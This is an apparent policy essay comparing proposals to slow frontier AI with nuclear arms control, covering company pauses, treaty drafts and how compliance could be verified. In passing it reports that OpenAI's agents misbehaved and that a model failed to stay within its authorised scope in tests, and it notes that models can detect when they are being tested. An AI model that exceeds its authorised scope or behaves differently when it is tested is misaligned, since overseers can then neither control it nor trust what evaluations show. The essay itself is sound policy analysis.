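President Trump rejected the idea the day after the September essay appeared. He said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that the United States should keep its lead because "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he then called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the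 United States. Amodei shares Trump's worry about losing the lead, and told CBS News that the toughest dilemma was what to do if China did not slow down. But a foreign government that read both men's statements would see that Anthropic was not speaking for the US government, which would have to deliver the restraint Anthropic proposed.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. He said that progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that American competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. He thought OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety. His support made the plan look less like a manoeuvre by one company, though competitors can also favour rules that suit them both.

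Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made that objection. He wrote that under Amodei's plan, a few powerful companies in one country would agree on the standards and on how fast the technology may advance, protected by a waiver from competition law. His objection is a milder form of the complaint of states asked to forgo frontier AI, and it comes from a company in a country allied to the United States.

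In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was then preparing to go public, and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because the government requires those supervisors and backs them with heavy fines. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for similar work will eventually apply for a job there. He likens the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's role as auditor of the energy company Enron, whose fraudulent accounts it approved.

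In Spence's terms, Karpf is saying that the signal is too easy to send, because a company that cared only about its market position might send it too. That is a good reason to discount proposals that would burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, but it applies less well to delays that lose Anthropic time or sales. Other critics thought the plan was too weak. Representative Greg Casar answered the November essay by promoting a bill, drafted with Senator Sanders, to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

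### Scoring the developers' actions

Companies' actions are better evidence than their proposals. An action is more convincing if it requires the developer to give something up, outsiders can observe it, and it binds the company's later leaders and its government.

| Act | Cost to the developer | Can outsiders observe it? | Does it bind successors and governments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's call for an IAEA-like body, 2023 | Almost none | Yes | No |
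| Anthropic's pledge to pause without adequate safeguards, dropped in February 2026 | None until it applied | The wording, but not the judgement behind it | No, Anthropic removed it |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Training time | Mostly on OpenAI's word | No |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Sales | Yes, since no product appears | No |
| Embedded evaluators, from September 2026 | Some secrecy | Partly, through the evaluators | No, the company can withdraw access |
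| Anthropic's delay of its next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Mostly on Anthropic's word | No |

OpenAI's founders raised an idea like Amodei's speed limit in 2023, when they wrote that the leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, with an international body behind the agreement. OpenAI went on building more capable models. This did not contradict the founders' statement, which had not committed the company to anything. In July 2026, senior staff at several rival companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down (Fortune, 2026). The letter showed that the worry had spread across companies, but the signatories gave up little by signing it.

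OpenAI's pauses were a larger sacrifice. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt in August to one kind of training for the company's latest models, and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause after further incidents with its agents, and it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI acted after its own systems had misbehaved, so the pauses were partly emergency repairs, and a company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same. Still, the pauses show that a leading developer can stop when it wants to.

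Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer. In November it went further and postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that the company put new frontier releases on hold until it became better at detecting misuse, and that no particular incident had prompted the training delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Because the delay was long by that standard and nothing had forced it, it is a stronger signal than OpenAI's August pause. But outsiders cannot tell when training would otherwise have begun, and Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. The company also bars each new frontier model from helping with research on later models for 14 days, except for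 safety work, which is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require.

Embedded evaluators could make such claims easier to check, since people inside the company would see when training starts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. The Chinese or Brazilian government would have a further reason for doubt, since the companies invite these evaluators in and can ask them to leave.

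Anthropic provides the clearest case of the commitment problem. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models, had included a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic removed the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer has the most to lose from pausing when rivals are close behind, so the new policy withdrew the promise in the situation where Anthropic would be most tempted to break it.

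Anthropic can reasonably argue that a lone pause might only hand the lead to a less careful company, and that it changed its policy openly instead of quietly ignoring it. The November delay also shows that it can still hold back without a rule requiring it to. Even so, the bargain would ask a state to promise to forgo a capability for many years, and that state now knows that a leading developer facing competition dropped its own written promise to stop within three years.

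### What a company cannot promise

Anthropic controlled the pledge it dropped, but it does not control much of what an asked state would want. A company cannot bind its government, which can order it to do what it had promised not to do. The US government did so in June 2026, when it made Anthropic cut off foreign users of its two newest models. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen whom Stan quotes, argued that once people describe an AI company's product as decisive for national security, the company stops being an ordinary technology company and becomes "strategic infrastructure". Other governments will then find it hard to treat its promises as those of a private business.

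A company also cannot bind its rivals. Between mid-October and the publication of Amodei's second essay, Google released four frontier models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. It contrasts AI with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists working on new DNA techniques agreed on how to limit the risks, and cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among competitors to slow down can look like a cartel.

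A third gap is that Anthropic's owners may change. The company was heading for a stock market listing in late 2026, after which investors who never made its promises would own part of it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. But it is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so a foreign government that had given up frontier training in reliance on Anthropic's word could not sue on that basis.

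### Whether governments can do better

A government, unlike a company, can impose the same limit on every developer in its territory. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require American companies to slow down, with little preparation, and could begin by ordering a temporary pause on improving frontier models. If so, the United States does not need China's consent to show that it is serious. So far it has chosen new talks with China and a voluntary accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord is not binding on anyone and places little burden on the companies.

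Governments also reverse their commitments. In 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from his predecessor's nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. A law passed by Congress is harder to reverse than a president's decision, which is one reason Amodei's November proposals would mean more to other governments as statutes than as company policy. But a later Congress could repeal those statutes, and American domestic law gives foreign states no rights against the United States.

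China has a credibility problem of its own. Its leaders offer open-source AI to developing countries, an offer that is attractive while Chinese models trail American ones and need users. If Chinese companies took the lead, keeping their best models private might be more profitable. Anthropic's May paper reports that some already do. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, but the incentive would exist regardless of who described it. Beijing can make its companies obey more easily than Washington can, but outsiders are less able to check whether it has, because China has no free press or independent courts to expose a broken promise.

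States without frontier developers have a better claim to make the demand, since nobody can accuse them of protecting a lead. When South Africa's president called for independent scientific evaluation of AI, nobody could reply that his own country was building frontier models. But such states lack the means to test the most capable models, so they depend on the leading developers and their governments for evidence of the danger.

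## What the leaders would have to give up in return

A government asked to forgo frontier AI will want to know what the leaders would give up. Robert Keohane's *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986) defines reciprocity as an exchange of roughly equal value in which each party's conduct depends on what the others have done. The leaders could offer four things in return, and existing weapons agreements contain examples of each.

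| What the leaders offer | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits | The leaders obey the same rule as everyone else from the start | Chemical Weapons Convention | The leaders have the most to lose, so they may refuse |
| Matched steps | Each side makes a cut when the other does, and can stop if the other stops | American and Russian arms treaties | Both sides need something they can hold back |
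| A later promise | The leaders keep the capability now and undertake to give it up | Article VI of the NPT | The asked states have to act first |
| Compensation | The leaders keep the capability and offer technology, money or security promises | Article IV of the NPT | The leaders can withdraw the benefit |

Nuclear and non-nuclear states cannot easily trade matching steps, because a non-nuclear state makes its whole contribution when it joins the NPT. If the five nuclear-weapon states then do too little in return, it cannot withdraw only part of that contribution. It can refuse new burdens, which Tannenwald found many non-nuclear states do, or leave the treaty.

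### The duty to negotiate on disarmament

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. In an advisory opinion of July 1996, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states must bring those negotiations to a conclusion as well as pursue them. The UN General Assembly had asked the court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges divided evenly on that question, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court held that using the weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide about a state whose survival was at stake.

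The opinion strengthened the legal case against the five, but no one could enforce it. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed all three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The court has never ruled on whether any of the five has broken Article VI.

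At the NPT's review conference in 2000, the five also gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. They set no date.

### From 70,300 warheads to 12,187

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by 83 per cent, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The timing suggests that the end of the Cold War did much more to cause this fall than the disarmament promise in Article VI of the NPT. The peak came sixteen years after the treaty entered into force, and most of the decline took place in the 1990s.

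The total number of nuclear warheads still falls each year only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for military use has begun to rise. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it was about 9,745 in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

The other three nuclear-weapon states are moving away from disarmament. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Britain had planned to reduce its stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised its ceiling to 260. In March 2026 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, ordered an increase and said that France would stop publishing the size of its arsenal.

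### The end of New START

The United States and Russia made many of their cuts in matched steps. Their 1991 treaty, START I, limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and required them to exchange information about their forces. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but pledged to respect the limits (Breaking Defense, 2026).

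New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's limits informally, but the United States did not respond. The two largest nuclear arsenals have had no legally binding limits since. Hours after New START expired, President Trump called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a new treaty, DW (2026) reported. His administration wants China to join.

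Trump met the presidents of China and Russia in Shenzhen on 19 November for 80 minutes. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but by December no negotiations had begun. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five nuclear-weapon states have had a formal dialogue since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament.

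Matched steps can therefore produce large cuts that outsiders can check, but they last only as long as both sides want them. The non-nuclear states benefited from New START but were not parties to it, so they had no say in whether it continued.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review how well they are carrying it out. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not submit the final draft for adoption because he knew there was no consensus.

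A dispute over Iran, more than disarmament, stymied the conference. One sentence in the draft barred Iran from ever seeking, developing or acquiring nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said that the United States insisted on naming Iran and that Iran refused. Iran also objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities.

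The conference's successive drafts are better evidence about Article VI than its failure to reach consensus. The first draft stated that extending the NPT indefinitely did not entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely. It also criticised the expansion of arsenals and referred to a successor to New START. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that all of this had been removed by the fourth revision. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments, even while accusing one another of endangering the treaty. The United States said afterwards that it would have accepted the weakened text.

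Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa said in a joint statement that they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states. Brazil, Egypt and South Africa also belong to BRICS, whose leaders asked for wider access to AI that September. If the leaders in AI offered a clause like Article VI, they would be offering it to governments that had just seen the original weakened.

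### Ukraine's security assurances

A state may also give up a capability in return for promises about its safety. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. It agreed to transfer them to Russia, and the last ones left in 1996. In exchange, Ukraine received fuel for its nuclear power stations and the promises in the Budapest Memorandum, which it signed with Russia, the United States and Britain in December 1994.

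The three promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to seek help from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about the commitments. Ukraine had wanted guarantees, but the Americans would give only "assurances", because a guarantee could have obliged them to fight.

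When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine called for consultations, but Russia did not attend. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later claimed that Russia had promised only that it would not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, although the memorandum also covers borders and the use of force. Russia invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and sent weapons, but the memorandum did not oblige them to do either.

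Keeping the warheads would not necessarily have made Ukraine safe. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine would have needed time and money to make the weapons usable, and it would have risked isolation in the meantime. But an AI bargain could repeat a fault in the memorandum. One of the states promising security was also the most likely attacker, and as a permanent member of the Security Council it could veto any action there. A state that gave up frontier AI in exchange for an American or Chinese promise not to use AI against it would be in a similar position. If the promise were broken, the state could declare the bargain over, but it would still be years behind in AI.

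### Whether disarmament by the few wins restraint from the many

Supporters of disarmament often claim that other states would do more against proliferation if the five nuclear-weapon states cut their arsenals. Cuts could make the rules seem fairer or take away an excuse for refusing inspections. But they could also make an American ally trust American protection less and want its own weapons.

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf concluded in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012) that progress on disarmament probably increases support for non-proliferation, but that the effect is modest and varies from state to state, since governments also consider their own security and domestic politics. Tannenwald's evidence fits this conclusion well.

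Matthew Kroenig was more sceptical in *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2016). He compared the size of the American arsenal over time with other states' behaviour, including whether they pursued nuclear weapons and how they voted on proliferation in the Security Council, and found no relationship. Rebecca Gibbons argued in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) that states joined non-proliferation agreements largely because the United States persuaded, rewarded and pressed them.

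Kroenig's result counts against the simple claim that fewer American warheads mean fewer new nuclear states. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because a government may care less about the number of warheads than about whether the five nuclear-weapon states seem to be keeping their promise. The 1990s are also hard to interpret, because the deepest cuts coincided both with decisions by South Africa, Ukraine and others to give up nuclear weapons and with the Indian and Pakistani tests and North Korea's first attempt to leave the NPT. A state with a dangerous neighbour had little reason to respond to American cuts.

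Restraint by the leaders might matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons. A cut in the American arsenal does little for India while China keeps its weapons. But if the leaders stopped training more capable models, a state that agreed to forgo them would no longer fall further behind, so it would give up less by agreeing. The nuclear studies do not test this effect, because the bomb's value to a new owner depends less on how fast the leading arsenals improve.

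### The Baruch Plan and the dispute over order

Two sides can agree on what each should give up and still disagree about who goes first. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, beginning with uranium mines. No state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the controls were working.

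Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

Whether disarmament or controls came first, one side would have been exposed. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, it would have had no way to detect a secret Soviet programme. If controls had come first, inspectors would have mapped Soviet mines and factories while the Americans kept their bombs and had a large say in when the controls were good enough. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

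The order was not the only obstacle. Stalin's government was already working on a bomb and might have rejected any plan that let foreigners inspect the country. It also did not help that the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks.

A similar dispute holds up nuclear talks today. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China has long said the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 warheads each, must make substantial cuts before asking it to accept limits. Amodei's plan for AI would deny China chips while negotiating a slowdown, so it too would have the weaker side accept a disadvantage before it knows what the stronger side will give up.

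The leaders and the states that forgo frontier AI could divide the exchange into steps small enough that neither side loses much if the other stops. This is easier when each side can see the other's steps, which is why the American-Soviet arms treaties relied on counting missiles and launchers.

### The 2023 treaty for a global compute cap

Some proposals for AI would bind the leaders from the start. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty that would apply the same limit to every party. The treaty would prohibit military and civilian AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers of systems above 10<sup>21</sup> operations would have to show that they were following safety rules. The parties would review the upper limit at least once a year and expect to lower it as algorithms improved.

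Miotti borrows the wording of Article VI of the NPT for a clause that would commit the parties to negotiate in good faith to end an AI arms race. The NPT has this kind of promise instead of a limit on the five nuclear-weapon states, while Miotti's treaty adds it to a limit that already applies to all parties. A new international agency could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that people could build and use human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

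The leaders would give up more than other states, because Miotti's draft treaty bans possessing and using systems above its cap as well as developing them. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times that cap, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its own draft agreement. Taken literally, Miotti's treaty would require American and Chinese companies to shut down products they sell. That is closer to disarmament than anything in the NPT. A country without such models would lose only access to foreign ones.

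### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a milder arrangement in 2024. The parties, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would decide when AI had reached that point. A developer could still go ahead if it convinced a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a set level. The Observatory suggests 0.002 per cent a year, a figure it takes from nuclear reactors.

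This treaty would require the leaders to give up almost nothing on the day they signed it, which makes it easier to accept. Once its condition was met, it would bind the most advanced developers first. Those behind could keep working until they reached the same point, which would reduce the leaders' advantage.

When the danger point arrived, a leader would have a strong motive to deny it, and the institutes making the judgement would belong to the governments concerned. Nobody can yet measure the risk of losing control to within a few thousandths of one per cent. Anthropic made a similar conditional promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and dropped it before ever having to pause. A treaty would be harder to drop than a company policy, but leaders would be just as tempted to drop it.

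### MIRI's draft agreement between the United States and China

MIRI, which thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, has drafted the most detailed of these proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues want limits that apply before anyone has built a dangerous model. They argue that developers cannot reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once such a model exists, governments also have to control its use, which is harder than preventing its training.

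The United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. The limits would be the same for every party:

- Training with more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Further training of an existing model (post-training) could use no more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations.
- Nobody could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

The highest limit is a tenth of the level above which the European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It is also below the estimated 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations used for R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. Anyone who owned more than 16 advanced chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

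The draft also restricts research, because a cap on computation alone would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations would fit under the cap after about two years. A single discovery can have a similar effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

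The parties would control or ban work on more efficient AI chips, on spreading training across many sites, and on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would still permit specialised AI for uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation. Scher and colleagues expect the rules to affect thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, and they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The restrictions could last for decades, until scientists had a track record of solving the problem of keeping AI under control.

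MIRI tries to avoid the dispute over order by building up in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking their own chips. Later they would notify each other of major training runs and test verification methods together before negotiating binding limits. Neither would have to stop training before it had seen how the other behaved.

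### What remains unequal under MIRI's limits

Unlike Amodei's plan, the MIRI draft does not aim to keep one country ahead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among its drawbacks. But it would cap new training and leave existing models in use. A company that had trained a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations before the agreement could keep selling it, while a newcomer could never train one with more than a hundredth of that. The research limits would also keep the newcomer from catching up through better algorithms. For finished models, the date of the agreement would work much like the NPT's cut-off date of 1 January 1967.

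Control of the agreement would be unequal too. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would decide by unanimity, so each member could veto changes. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 10<sup>23</sup> operations would need the approval of American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that these two countries matter most and that a small council can change the limits quickly. Those are good reasons for the two to agree first, but they do not explain why other parties should have no vote once they have accepted the same limits. The draft allows the council to expand but does not require it to.

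The parties could address the first problem by giving newcomers access to the older models or shutting those models down, and the second by reserving council seats for states without frontier developers. These changes would require the leaders to give up more than the current draft does.

### Why a leader might refuse

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be reason enough to agree. A government that accepted that figure would have little reason to race, because winning would not protect it, but one that thought the danger remote would see only the sacrifices, including lower profits, falling share prices and the exposure of secrets to foreign inspectors. The leaders would have to give up the same things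 in either case, so whether they agree depends largely on evidence about the danger that both governments trust.

Even a worried government might fear being cheated. The draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can keep using existing AI, but a country that broke the agreement could quickly use those chips to train a new model. If the parties destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, according to Scher and colleagues, but everyone would also lose most of AI's present benefits.

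Of the two leading countries, the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, while China would give up the chance to overtake it and would have to accept limits while the United States had far more computing power. Either could conclude that the other was getting the better deal. The American lead is small, though, which weakens the American objection. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Such a short lead is worth much less than one lasting decades, unless the US government expects those months to be decisive.

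It is harder for a country to give up something it already relies on than to forgo something it has not built. "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them," Trump said in Shenzhen. Miotti's 2023 treaty would require the harder sacrifice, because companies would have to shut down models that people use every day. The MIRI draft would mostly require the leaders to forgo models that do not yet exist, so it should be easier to accept now than after several more generations of AI. The conditional treaty postpones the sacrifice until the leaders are close to building the forbidden system, when they would find it hardest to stop.

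## How compliance would be checked

A government that wants an agreement may still hold back if it cannot tell whether others are complying. The IAEA's nuclear safeguards are the most developed answer to this problem. People who design AI agreements borrow heavily from them, although software leaves far fewer physical traces than uranium.

### Safeguards as accounting

Safeguards work much like the audit of a bank. A state first declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each facility that handles it. Operators record everything that enters, leaves or changes form, and the state reports the figures. About once a year the operator measures what is actually there, and the agency compares the result with the books:

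*material unaccounted for* = (*opening stock* + *additions* − *removals*) − *measured closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 80 kg and then measures 517 kg. It should hold 520 kg, so 3 kg are unaccounted for. Some plutonium sticks in pipes and no instrument is exact, so the shortfall doesn't prove that anyone took the material. In a large plant that handled 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent would leave 80 kg uncertain, enough for several bombs.

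For this reason the IAEA also uses seals and cameras. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a container, and a camera shows whether anyone has moved it. The agency has more than 23,000 seals, 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors in place, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote in their notes to the MIRI draft agreement. Inspectors visit to check the seals, count and weigh items, take samples and compare the results with the records.

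### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked what states had declared, and they had few means of looking for anything else. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a party to the NPT with facilities under safeguards, had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in response. A state that accepts it also declares its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and its manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to check for tiny particles of enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues count 144 states that allowed such visits in June 2025. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

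The International Atomic Energy Agency also relies on intelligence from governments. In 1993 such intelligence led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month. Inspectors can thus expose a suspicious refusal even when they can't enter the site.

### Significant quantities and detection deadlines

The IAEA judges how much missing nuclear material matters using the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for manufacturing losses, so it is not the physical minimum for a bomb, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The IAEA also sets target times for detecting a diversion.

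| Material | Significant quantity | Detection target |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The targets roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Separated plutonium is nearly ready to use, while reactor fuel needs further enrichment. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the targets are based on the cautious assumptions that the state has already built the secret plants it needs and has made and tested the rest of the weapon. The agency may accept longer times where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material.

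The deadlines are meant to give other governments warning of a breakout, an attempt to acquire the forbidden capability before anyone can respond. If a state needs six weeks to finish a bomb and inspectors notice after four, other governments have two weeks to act.

### Inspection in the five nuclear-weapon states

Nearly all these duties fall on states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards only through voluntary offers, which let the agency inspect selected civilian facilities. These states may also withdraw material from safeguards. The agency's findings for 2024, reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, therefore covered only selected facilities in the five. Under its protocol (UK government, 2018), Britain reports on uranium mines and concentration plants involved in production for a non-nuclear-weapon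 state.

The difference exists because safeguards check a promise not to divert material to weapons, which the five nuclear-weapon states never made. The treaty does not assign any inspector to check the promises they did make.

### Five ways to check an AI agreement

The MIRI draft includes inspection rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by the draft's lead author, catalogues 28 ways to check limits on research, including both established tools, such as search warrants, and software that nobody has yet built. The main methods in the two works differ widely in what they can detect.

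| Method | Can detect | Misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring and tracking chips | Diverted chips and large undeclared sites | Small clusters, especially of chips sold before tracking began | Registers could start soon, but a full inventory would be hard |
| Inspecting data centres | Undeclared chips and suspicious patterns of use | Anything at a site nobody has declared or found | People and cameras are available; secure chip features are years away |
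| Checking training runs | Runs that are too large or use new methods | Training on unmonitored chips | Code review is possible; proof of the data used is experimental |
| Monitoring research | Banned work at known organisations | Small secret teams | Interviews are ready; automated review needs development |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects with no visible footprint | Projects whose members stay silent | Ready |

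### Counting chips

The MIRI draft starts with an inventory, as safeguards do. Within 120 days each state would have to find every cluster above the draft's limit of 16 Nvidia H100 chips and submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. States would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

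Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This would be easier for as long as the supply chain stays concentrated, which Belfield's plan also relies on. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips.

Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, since they come in whole units and leave no residue in pipes. The opening inventory is the hard part. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 chips, are unsure whether they could find sites with 1,000, and expect them to have serious difficulty below 100. The draft's limit of 16 chips falls in that last range.

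That limit plays the same role for chips as the significant quantity does for uranium. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the amount of computation for which the draft requires approval, and two years to reach the amount it bans. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 chips could reach the banned amount in little more than a day. Monthly visits would therefore be too infrequent at a large data centre, and the draft requires continuous monitoring.

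### Inside the data centre

The draft lets inspectors work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure electricity use, heat and network traffic. Training a model usually requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished one does, so traffic can help distinguish the two. Inspectors could also require slow connections between chips, which would let a company run models for its customers but make large-scale training impractical.

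Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If the inspectors still could not tell whether the declaration was true, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Features built into the chips might eventually replace some of these visits. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions secure enough to use against a capable state trying to avoid detection. They had seen little progress since then. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend on having people on site.

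### What a training run did

For training that needs approval, the draft limits developers to a list of permitted techniques, because the amount of computation they use doesn't show what they did with it. Reviewers would check the code for new methods, which could be evidence of forbidden research elsewhere. Scher considers this one of the most useful checks. A secret group might test an idea on a few chips, but it would want a large cluster to exploit the idea, and the large clusters would be monitored.

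Training data is harder to verify. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data a developer used, but none is ready for inspectors to use. An unexplained jump in a finished model's test scores would also suggest hidden progress. But abilities are hard to predict, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a surprising score would justify an investigation without proving a violation.

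Checks on training also don't cover how people use existing models, and a sufficiently capable model could itself carry out forbidden research. Companies already use automated filters to look for dangerous requests, and they could make the filters look for AI research too. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the filters covered every chip.

### Monitoring research

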